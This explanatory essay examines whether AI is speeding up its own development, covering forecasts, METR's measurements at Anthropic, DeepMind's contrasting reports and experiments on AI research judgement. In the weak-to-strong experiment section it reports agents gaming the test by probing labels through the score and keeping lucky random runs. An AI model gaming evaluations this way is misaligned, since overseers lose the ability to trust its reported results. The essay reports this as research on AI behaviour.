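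The argument about compounding errors has not held up well. It depends on models being unable to recover from a mistake, but an agent that runs its code, sees it fail and tries again recovers routinely. Models could hardly finish week-long tasks otherwise. The argument about world models is harder to assess. AI research happens in code, text and numbers, so a system that couldn't load a dishwasher might still train its successor. But choosing an experiment means predicting what it will probably reveal, and LeCun thinks language models are bad at this kind of prediction.

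Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also computer scientists, object on different grounds. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because their owners had to reorganise the work around it. They expect AI to spread at a similar pace, however quickly the models improve. They also doubt that more research means proportionally more progress. The number of AI papers has grown exponentially, but researchers tend to pursue popular ideas and neglect others. Thousands of copies of one model might well do this even more.

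In his latest comment, on METR's November update, Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). He added that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

Slow adoption across the economy is weak evidence about whether AI can build its own successors without people, because an AI company can start using its own tools within weeks. The crowding argument is more relevant. If progress depends on unpopular ideas, a company could automate nearly all its research and still get stuck.

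Most of the sceptics don't forecast a stall. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*) that he sees AI "continuing to progress" and perhaps speeding up. He reads Anthropic's figures as a sign that the technology is helpful, not as "a great leap". Arun Rao, who teaches at UCLA, expects "a longer journey than Anthropic expects". *RSI Is the New AGI* describes recursive self-improvement as distant and probably requiring a number of breakthroughs. These sceptics disagree with Anthropic more about how far off it is than about whether AI is heading there, so evidence of continuing progress doesn't refute them.

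Even if AI progress stalled, existing models would still bring change. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a programme in which Anthropic used Mythos Preview to look for security flaws, the model found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software, faster than people could repair them. Anthropic thinks that with models no better than those of June, a company of 100 people could increasingly do the work of 1,000.

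### AI does the work and people choose the direction

In one scenario, AI gets better at carrying out research and engineering, people remain better at deciding what to do, and an AI company still speeds up because each person can direct more work. Anthropic wrote in June that the evidence suggested we were "likely heading into this scenario", and it argues that the speed-up would happen even if Claude never acquired good research judgement. OpenAI's goal for 2028, a capable AI researcher under human supervision, fits much the same scenario.

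METR's November results fit this picture. Besides the long tasks, it set some that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations for METR, and its staff found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America, drawing on a report by MIT Technology Review, attributes the gap to how models learn. Reinforcement learning works well in coding and mathematics, where software can check an answer at once. It is harder to apply to choices such as a new research direction, where success is vague or slow to show. Faisal reports that OpenAI sees the same gap in its own data.

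Progress in this future could still be very fast. Anthropic imagines 100-person companies doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 people, a hundredfold to thousandfold gain. That is hard to reconcile with people choosing all the directions, which Anthropic puts at a single-digit percentage of the work. If that share is 5% and people do it no faster than before, Amdahl's law limits each person to getting 20 times as much done, even if AI does everything else instantly. A hundredfold gain would require cutting the human share to 1%, and a thousandfold gain to 0.1%.

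At 0.1%, a project that once took someone a working year would get about two hours of that person's attention. That person might use AI's advice to decide faster, or leave all but the largest decisions to AI. Either way, "people choose the direction" would mean that people approve a plan AI drew up. The arithmetic doesn't rule out a company going further and dropping the approval.

This future may last, or it may lead to a closed loop. It would last if AI never learned to choose well, or if companies and governments decided to keep people in the process even after it had. Amodei proposed speed limits in November to try to bring about the second case.

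### How the loop could close

Anthropic's case for a closed loop starts with how AI has advanced so far. Years pass between big ideas such as the Transformer and the mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of a network works on each input. In between, researchers make a system larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is already good at this kind of work. If most progress comes from this work, progress depends largely on how many experiments a company can run and how quickly it gets the results.

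Anthropic suggests that judgement, the remaining step, may be one more skill that AI lacks for a while and then acquires. Earlier models could not explain why a joke is funny, work out what another person believes or solve riddles about language, but later models learned to do all three. Anthropic also has early evidence that Claude is getting better at choosing the next step in an investigation.

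This is a good argument against the view that machines can never have judgement, but a weaker argument that they will have it soon. The internet is full of jokes and explanations of jokes, whereas records of research decisions are scarcer and almost never show what would have happened if the researcher had chosen differently. AI companies have an unusual supply of such records because their agents now log enormous numbers of experiments. Whether those logs are enough to train good judgement is an empirical question.

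The history is also consistent with AI building its own successors without people, then improving more and more slowly once incremental work has exhausted what the current design allows. The system would then need to find a new design as important as the Transformer, although several generations of improvement might make that easier.

Some writers who accept the argument expect much more than it supports. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein thinks Anthropic is right to warn of the danger but understates it. He expects the development of advanced models to become "instantaneous". A closed loop would remove the wait for people, but each successor would still have to be trained, which takes time on a limited number of chips.

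### Forecasts of different events

Forecasters now give dates for the closed loop and for events that people often confuse with it. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote the June essay, gave a probability of more than 60% to an AI model "fully training its successor by the end of 2028", in the words of Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Clark described a system that, when told "Make a better version of yourself", "just goes off and does that completely autonomously". This matches the definition of full recursive self-improvement, except that it doesn't require the successor to be able to do the same.

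The AI Futures Project forecasts how good AI will be at research, not whether people will still be involved. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will "likely arrive at some point in 2027", assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A company could pass that point and still keep people in the process, so it would not have full recursive self-improvement. It could also remove people before that point if AI researchers were worse than the best people but much cheaper.

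The same update gives "a 35-65% chance" that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", meaning AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, will arrive before 2028. This would be a far broader achievement than building a successor.

The AI Futures Project had already moved its dates several times. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone concerns only programming, and is reached when a company would sooner lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They no longer liked to base forecasts on time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon would amount to full automation of coding, or whether any finite horizon would. They preferred to extrapolate how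 much AI speeds up programmers.

Lifland and colleagues changed their minds in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had put the chance of so large an effect from AI by November below 4%. Their simple extrapolations after the report put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. The median was later when the runs also had to match the slower pace of May.

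The agreement between these methods offers limited reassurance, because several of them start from the same few measurements at one company. Lifland and colleagues also say that they wrote quickly and couldn't establish why their earlier model had been wrong. METR itself put the overall speed-up at anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and if the true figure is near the bottom of that range, much of the reason for the new dates disappears. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the same report as showing no bottleneck that would keep progress from accelerating further. He adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation could fail, since a bottleneck may not show up before progress reaches it.

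Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as early as 2027. That forecast is about what AI can do, and it could come true while people still direct every training run.

The forecasters' records don't settle whom to believe. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had been somewhat slower than in their scenario, at about 65% of its pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Most other people underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records on world events, underestimated it most, and that AI researchers underestimated it too.

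Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. By Todd's rule of thumb, what they expected in six months took six to eighteen months. If Clark's forecast slipped in the same proportion, the date could fall anywhere from the end of 2028 to well into the 2030s. The rule is useful for predicting next year's models, but much less useful for a forecast like this one.

### Warnings and self-interest

Anthropic published its June essay days after it confidentially filed to go public, and not long after a funding round that valued it at close to $1 trillion. Critics noticed the timing. Giansiracusa told Scientific American, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down", and said he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big AI companies were "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". Money is also going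 to newer companies. The analyst Michael Spencer observed that the latest batch of huge early funding rounds had gone to start-ups working on recursive self-improvement.

Investors might well pay more for a company whose product speeds up its own research. In *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, Timnit Gebru and Emily M. Bender discuss incidents in which AI models broke into computer systems. They argue that the real failure was poor security, and that talk of a "runaway model" shifts the blame from the company to its product. A warning that AI may escape human control could also benefit a company by giving it the same excuse.

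Axios put a milder version of the charge to Clark, calling the company's plans for self-improvement research partly "a positioning play". Clark replied, "The motivation has always been: Tell the whole story". He said this sometimes means talking about risks and sometimes about abundance. Anthropic did not answer Scientific American's questions about whether it had overstated what its systems can do.

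Anthropic's warnings can be both sincere and self-interested. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, found in the essay "a bit of navel-gazing, some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs". That seems about right. Anthropic admitted that lines of code overstate its productivity and that its staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, and it would have left out both points if it had been writing only to sell. Warnings have also come from outside Anthropic. In September a group of AI pioneers and executives said the world wasn't ready for a rapid intelligence explosion, as Olson (2026) reported in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*.

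The charge is stronger against the evidence than against the motives. Anthropic chooses which internal figures to publish, and it redacted key evidence from METR's report. The AI Futures Project is independent of Anthropic, but METR's report was the largest reason for its new forecast. A forecast of superhuman researchers in 2027 therefore depends heavily on evidence that Anthropic controls and outsiders can't check. Some sceptics have interests too. LeCun's company, for example, is betting on a rival design.

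### The facts in dispute

The people who hold these views agree that AI writes most of the code at the leading companies and that models can finish long tasks when software can check the result. They disagree about whether this makes AI progress faster. The sceptics are right to call agents helpful tools if they mainly produce more code, experiments and ideas than anyone can use. But if Anthropic is advancing twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, then partial self-improvement is already powerful.

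They also disagree about judgement. Those who expect a stall think present training methods can't give AI good judgement, while Clark expects AI to have it within a couple of years. People will go on choosing research directions because they are better at it only if AI's judgement keeps lagging while its other abilities improve. If later models attempt the same judgement tasks that METR used, the results will help to distinguish these cases. So will changes in the gap that Naam measured, which should narrow if skill at tests carries over to ordinary research.

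Another dispute is about what limits research once labour is cheap. In its argument for a closed loop, Anthropic treats progress as mostly a matter of running more experiments, faster. Barnett thinks data and compute will limit progress, while Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that new ideas grow in proportion to the amount of research. Depending on who is right, a company with a million AI researchers might improve its models many times faster than today, or a shortage of chips might hold it back.

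## Is AI already speeding up AI progress?

An AI company can write far more code than before without its models improving any faster. People who say that AI is speeding up AI progress may mean that the company produces more code, that each person gets more work done, that research advances faster, or that the models gain capability faster. Capability growth matters most for judging how powerful partial self-improvement already is, and it is the hardest of the four to measure.

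### From lines of code to better models

At a hypothetical AI laboratory, each engineer merges 1,000 lines of code a week. The laboratory runs 50 experiments a month, which is all its chips allow, and bugs ruin ten of them. Its models gain ten points a year on a capability index, five from better methods and five from training on more chips.

The engineers then get AI agents, and each engineer merges 8,000 lines of code a week. Much of the extra code is for tests, dashboards and repairs they would otherwise have skipped, so they finish only about twice as much of their planned work. The chips still run 50 experiments a month, but bugs now ruin only two of them. If better methods arrive in proportion to usable results, they add six points a year instead of five, while the extra chips still add five.

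| Quantity | Before | With agents | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines merged per engineer each week | 1,000 | 8,000 | 8 times |
| Planned projects finished per person each year | 6 | 12 | 2 times |
| Usable experiments a month | 40 | 48 | 1.2 times |
| Points of capability gained a year | 10 | 11 | 1.1 times |

A real laboratory could do better than this by using the spare labour to design cheaper or more informative experiments. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a more general way to convert a speedup in software progress into a speedup in overall AI progress. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by software efficiency, and faster research improves only the software. If compute and software each supply half of the growth, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate.

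Research in turn needs both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra treats the two as equally important, which means that with a fixed supply of compute, the speed of research rises with the square root of labour. Tripling it takes nine times the labour. The same two steps give these results for other gains:

| Work done per person | Speed of research | Growth in capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
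| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |

Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the gain needed for a doubling to perhaps tenfold, though she stresses how uncertain this is. Her figure falls between Redwood Research's fivefold and the fortyfold implied by Anthropic's estimate. The conversion depends on its assumptions. For example, if labour matters more than compute, a smaller gain per person is enough.

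### Anthropic's code and its staff poll

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code as well as suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Favaro and Clark also give the eightfold figure against a baseline of 2021–2025. Output was already rising in 2025, so the two comparisons can't be exactly the same, but the difference matters less than the difficulty of judging what a line of code is worth.

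Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, so they have no obvious reason to pad their code. But when code takes less effort to write, people take on work they would once have skipped. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand in Anthropic's API, which other companies' programs use to access its models. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But without Claude, Anthropic would probably have left most of those errors alone, so it's hard to say that the company saved four years. The fixes helped customers but may not make the next model any better.

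The same thing is happening outside AI companies. Programmers saved about a billion changes in 2025 to GitHub, the site that hosts much of the world's software. By mid-2026 they and their AI agents were saving 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year, though the world's software had plainly not become 14 times as useful.

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, asking them to compare their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been doing anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. It still finds it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

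METR had criticised an earlier staff survey, used in Anthropic's February risk report, for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. The March poll had a decent sample size, but respondents still had to imagine doing their jobs without AI, which gets harder the longer they have worked with it.

The trend in such answers might be more reliable than any single answer. The AI Futures Project points out that Anthropic's staff estimates rose from 1.25 times in September 2025 to four times in April 2026, and that a constant tendency to exaggerate wouldn't produce such a rise. But the samples differ, since the September figure came from about 30 of the heaviest Claude Code users. The project's forecasters discounted the surveys heavily. In August, Kokotajlo put the speed-up in coding at about twofold and cited a private estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research of 1.7 times for all AI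 research labour.

### METR's trials with programmers

There is good evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them. In the first half of 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers from large open-source projects. The programmers listed 246 tasks they meant to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. If the programmers had decided for themselves, they would have chosen AI for the tasks it suits, which would have made it look more helpful than it is.

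The programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but they had believed it made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026). They therefore misjudged the effect by a factor of about 1.5. An error of the same size would reduce the fourfold gain in Anthropic's poll to a little under threefold. The error may not carry over to different people using much better tools, but it suggests that a poll can be far off and still have some value.

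The slowdown did not recur in METR's second experiment (METR, 2026), which began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 tasks, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The returning programmers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero, so the results were compatible with no speed-up.

METR thinks the experiment missed much of the benefit, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One described avoiding jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20 hours alone. Leaving out such jobs removes the cases where AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse. Programmers who ran several agents at once also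 struggled to record how long each task took.

In a reanalysis titled *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) estimated that AI sped up work by 6% overall and by 12% on tasks that programmers had expected it to shorten substantially. The programmer who gained most was about 25% faster. These gains are modest even where programmers expected large ones, although the analysis can't measure the speed-up on tasks that nobody submitted.

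METR judged that programmers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than they had been a year before, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much faster. Both experiments also tested much older models than AI companies now use. METR has considered giving everyone the same tasks, or assigning each person to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. The second design would stop people from holding back selected tasks, though those most attached to AI could still refuse to join.

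If AI were making research faster, better methods should also appear more often. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for this in public records, including nanoGPT and CIFAR-10, which track how quickly people can train a small network to a fixed standard on text and images respectively. Language models had contributed to recent record times in both, but by August neither showed a clear change in pace like those METR saw in mathematics and the discovery of software flaws. METR found this puzzling because researchers had reported in January that a simple model, run cheaply, had improved on the best known answers to all five optimisation problems they tried.

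This is evidence against a general speed-up in finding better training methods. It is weaker evidence about the largest companies, which keep their best methods private and have far more compute for running agents.

### Twice as fast at one company

METR's study of Anthropic measured capability itself. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks with the company's records and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

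The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that the score of Anthropic's best models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and has risen by about 29 points a year since then. That is about 1.9 times as fast, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

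Mowshowitz notes that one could argue from the public models alone that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos Preview and then continued at its old pace. With Anthropic's internal models included, a lasting change in pace looks more likely. METR dated each internal model by when most employees could first use it, so models that Anthropic never released still count towards the trend.

But the confidence interval understates the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later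 rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow before late 2025, so even an ordinary year would look fast by comparison.

METR based its overall estimate, about double the historical rate, on more than the index, and most but not all of its team agreed with the estimate. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not apply to messier work.

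The cause is less certain than the speed-up. METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not grow fast enough to explain it. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they try far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026, but a smaller share in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed.

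Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project used these findings to estimate that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical pace. A simple calculation gives the same answer, since progress at 1.9 times the old rate is 90% faster, and 80% of that is 72%. The estimate combines a benchmark trend with METR's guess about the cause, so it depends on both and isn't a separate measurement. The result would be 1.2 times with the 1.4 figure and an AI share of one half, or 2.6 times with a threefold speed-up and METR's 80%.

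Another check is Cotra's conversion, which implies that each researcher would have to get roughly ten times as much done for AI to have nearly doubled progress. Cotra notes that this agrees surprisingly well with informal polls in October, in which Anthropic's staff put their own gain at about twelvefold on average. But staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Kokotajlo's August estimate for coding was only twofold, which by the same conversion would speed up progress by about 20%. Either researchers' productivity rose enormously within a few months, or outsiders had badly underestimated it, or AI is responsible for less of the speed-up than METR guessed. The conversion may also overstate how much extra labour a given speed-up requires. On the public evidence, AI has probably made Anthropic's progress somewhat faster, and a near-doubling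 is plausible but not established.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a gain above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the figures in the private version.

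A month later Amodei wrote that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mostly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. He gave no measurement. A speed-up of 1.97 would fit both descriptions, so the change of tone needn't reflect new data. His dates fit METR's index less well, because it turns upwards in October 2025, not in the summer of 2026. AI's contribution to progress may have changed that summer. In one version of their forecast, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI sped up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May, against 1.7 in November. That pattern would support Amodei, but the May figure is an estimate. He also said that the process was starting "across the industry", though one of Anthropic's largest rivals had different results.

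### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind. "End-to-end" means the whole process from idea to finished model, rather than single steps such as coding. AI was automating some of the work, but people remained involved. The news site Decrypt reported that month that AI was writing most of the production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It also reported that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more compute and greater organisational investment.

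In a Financial Times interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities and faster releases, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He was talking about partial self-improvement. Faisal (2026) adds in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu expected people to keep overseeing the process and did not claim that it ran on its own.

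These accounts can both be true, because AI can be a major factor in progress without making progress faster than before. Suppose a laboratory's index has always risen by ten points a year, but the easy ideas are running out and people alone would now manage only seven. If AI supplies the other three, it is a major factor in the year's gains, but the index still rises by ten. The October finding is about the overall rate, while Kavukcuoglu was explaining where recent gains had come from.

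His remark about faster releases is also compatible with steady progress in capability. Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, each with a different balance between speed and depth. AI may have helped staff tune, test and ship these variants sooner, but all four belong to one generation, so counting releases would overstate progress. Three of the four came out after Argon, the model the October report describes, so AI may have begun to contribute more in the meantime, though a few weeks is a short time for such a change to show in a trend.

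The two statements also had different purposes. Reporting significant acceleration in a safety report would bring the company closer to the thresholds that call for stronger safeguards, while describing fast improvement in a newspaper interview makes the company look good. If Kavukcuoglu meant that AI had made the index itself rise faster, he was either contradicting the October finding or describing a very recent change. Google DeepMind has not published a later index that would settle the question.

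The contrast with Anthropic is harder to explain away, because both companies use AI to write most of their code but only Anthropic's index has started rising faster. Anthropic may use its models more effectively for research, or its slow stretch in 2025 may have exaggerated its later gain. The two indexes may also measure different things. Until comparable data exist, Google DeepMind's result is a good reason to treat METR's as evidence about Anthropic, not the whole industry.

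### What a convincing measurement would need

A better test would measure how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls. Suppose that matching a certain model took 100 units of training compute in one year, 33 the next and 11 the year after. Software efficiency would be improving at a steady threefold a year. If the requirement instead fell from 33 to about 4 in the last year, efficiency would have improved ninefold that year. Because such gains multiply, a ninefold improvement equals two years of threefold improvement, so software would be advancing twice as fast as before.

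This separates the effect of better methods from that of bigger budgets, which ordinary benchmark trends combine. The nanoGPT and CIFAR-10 records do something similar on a tiny scale. For frontier models, the test would have to count the compute used for pretraining, reinforcement learning and answering. The AI Futures Project warns that a single figure for training compute describes modern models less and less well. The test should also include new, open-ended tasks, because a company can tune its models to familiar benchmarks.

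Such a series could show that progress had sped up, but not that AI was the cause. To test that, a company could borrow the design that METR considered for programmers. It could randomly give some research teams its newest model and others an older one, with the same compute for experiments, and compare the improvements each group found over several months. Even a small trial would be more informative than another staff poll, though teams would share discoveries, which would obscure the difference between the groups, and a company in a race would be reluctant to slow down half its researchers.

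Companies already have most of the figures for the first test. Mowshowitz lists what Anthropic let METR examine, including benchmark scores for internal models, training compute in each domain, and measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning. Outsiders would also need to know when staff first used each model, how many researchers worked on it, and how the company divided its compute between experiments and research agents. No leading company publishes all of this.

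Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a fair reason to withhold a training method, and detailed compute figures could also help a rival. But rivals would learn much less from a yearly figure for how far the compute Anthropic needs to match an older model has fallen.

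## Can AI choose what research to do?

A company can speed up its research with AI that only follows instructions, but it can't take people out of the process until AI also decides what to research. Anthropic sees the lack of this ability as the gap between Claude and a system that could design its own successor. Choosing well matters because an agent can run an experiment flawlessly and still waste a month's compute if the experiment wasn't worth running.

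*TastyBench*, a post from December 2025, divides research judgement into strategic taste, which is choosing what to work on, and tactical taste, which is choosing how to work on it. Strategic taste includes finding a good problem and noticing when an odd result deserves investigation. Tactical taste includes designing experiments and interpreting their results. Researchers know far more about AI's tactical taste, because they can give a model a problem and measure its progress.

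The main experiments leave different decisions to AI, and each needs some way of telling whether the AI decided well.

| Experiment | What people fixed | What AI chose | The standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up training code | The program, the goal and the correctness checks | Edits to the code | Running time |
| Training a strong model with a weak teacher | The problem, the score and some starting directions | Methods and experiments | Score on test data |
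| Correcting a researcher's detour | The problem and the work so far | One next step | A Claude judge with hindsight |
| Designing experiments for a fixed coder | The problem and the score | Every experiment | Compute needed to match an expert |
| Rewriting a research agent | The tasks and the rule for accepting changes | Changes to the agent's software | Score on hidden data |
| Comparing research proposals | The proposals | The better one | Researchers' opinions |

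### A fixed goal and a stopwatch

Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model a program that trains a small AI network and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the program 4 times as fast.

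Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so its real models won't necessarily train 52 times faster. If a program takes 100 minutes and Claude cuts that to just under two, the speedup is about 52 times. If engineers had already cut the time to two and a half minutes, the same final version would be only 1.3 times faster. Engineers have spent years optimizing the code for frontier models, because every wasted hour of a large training run is expensive.

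Comparing models with one another, or with a person, is fairer because they all start from the same code. Claude's improvement over that year was therefore real and very large. But the test needs little judgement about what is worth doing, because the goal never changes, each attempt takes almost no resources, and timing immediately shows whether an edit helped.

### Agents that design their own experiments

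In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that gave AI much more freedom. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude agents to find a method for weak-to-strong supervision, which is training a strong model with only a weaker one as its teacher. This is a small-scale version of the problem people would face if they had to supervise AI more capable than themselves.

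In the main task, the weak teacher predicts which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, and its labels are often wrong. The strong student, a model about eight times as large, learns from those labels. A method's score is the share of the gap it closes between the teacher's accuracy and the accuracy the student reaches when trained on correct labels. If the teacher were right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels were right 80% of the time, a method that brought the student to 70% would close half the gap.

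Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods based on earlier papers, and the best recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in a further five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. They proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared results on a forum. One of their stranger methods, which recovered 75% on its own, was to examine how the strong model grouped the examples internally, then train it on the half whose labels best fitted that grouping.

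The agents clearly can do research of this kind, but the contest was uneven. The people tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. Two people working eight-hour days for a week would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' time. The agents could submit answers to the final test as often as they liked, and some used this to cheat. An agent could work out the correct label by changing one answer and watching whether the score rose. Others trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the one that scored best by luck. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, so they tried two of the methods on new kinds of data. The best one worked for both mathematics and programming, and the other only for mathematics.

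Besides the problem and the score, people gave each agent in the successful run a different, loosely worded research direction. When agents started without one, they soon settled on the same few approaches, such as training the student on its own outputs. They also progressed more slowly and finished with a lower score. But more detailed guidance didn't help. In early trials, agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow or choose from a list of specific ideas.

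The results did not carry over cleanly to a production-scale model. Wen and colleagues applied one of the leading methods to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The gain was half a percentage point, too little to distinguish from noise. They used a method that had recovered 78% in the small experiment, not the one that had recovered 97%, and they suspect they applied it badly. But they also found that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

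A follow-up in August had more success with transfer. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five agents to work on ten faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score on the benchmarks they were optimising. Their methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large, although these models had at most 14 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model.

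For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to write a proposal. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven faults that people attempted, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and couldn't revise them, whereas the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The result shows the value of repeated attempts but is weak evidence of whether people or agents have better first ideas.

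This time, thirty runs that began from a researcher's idea ended at about the same level as thirty that didn't. The agents used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8 instead of 4.6, and read a shared survey of the literature before starting. The survey may have served the same purpose as the human directions in April. The agents still chose similar methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same published technique, but it was a good one and they kept refining it.

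Chen, Wen and Kirchner also ran a trial closer to building a successor. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training. A weaker model had therefore done a useful part of a stronger model's post-training. But people had chosen the ten faults, the audit and the training method, and Anthropic did not test whether the improvement would survive heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks.

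### Choosing the next step

Agents that try 150 methods may succeed through volume more than judgement. Anthropic has also tested single decisions, using records of its researchers' work with Claude between January and March 2026. It found 129 moments when a researcher investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, took a detour. It showed Claude models only what had happened before the detour and asked each for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's.

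Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. By April 2026, Mythos Preview won 64% of the time.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so these figures do not show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 other moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and the models did better than the researcher only about 20% of the time.

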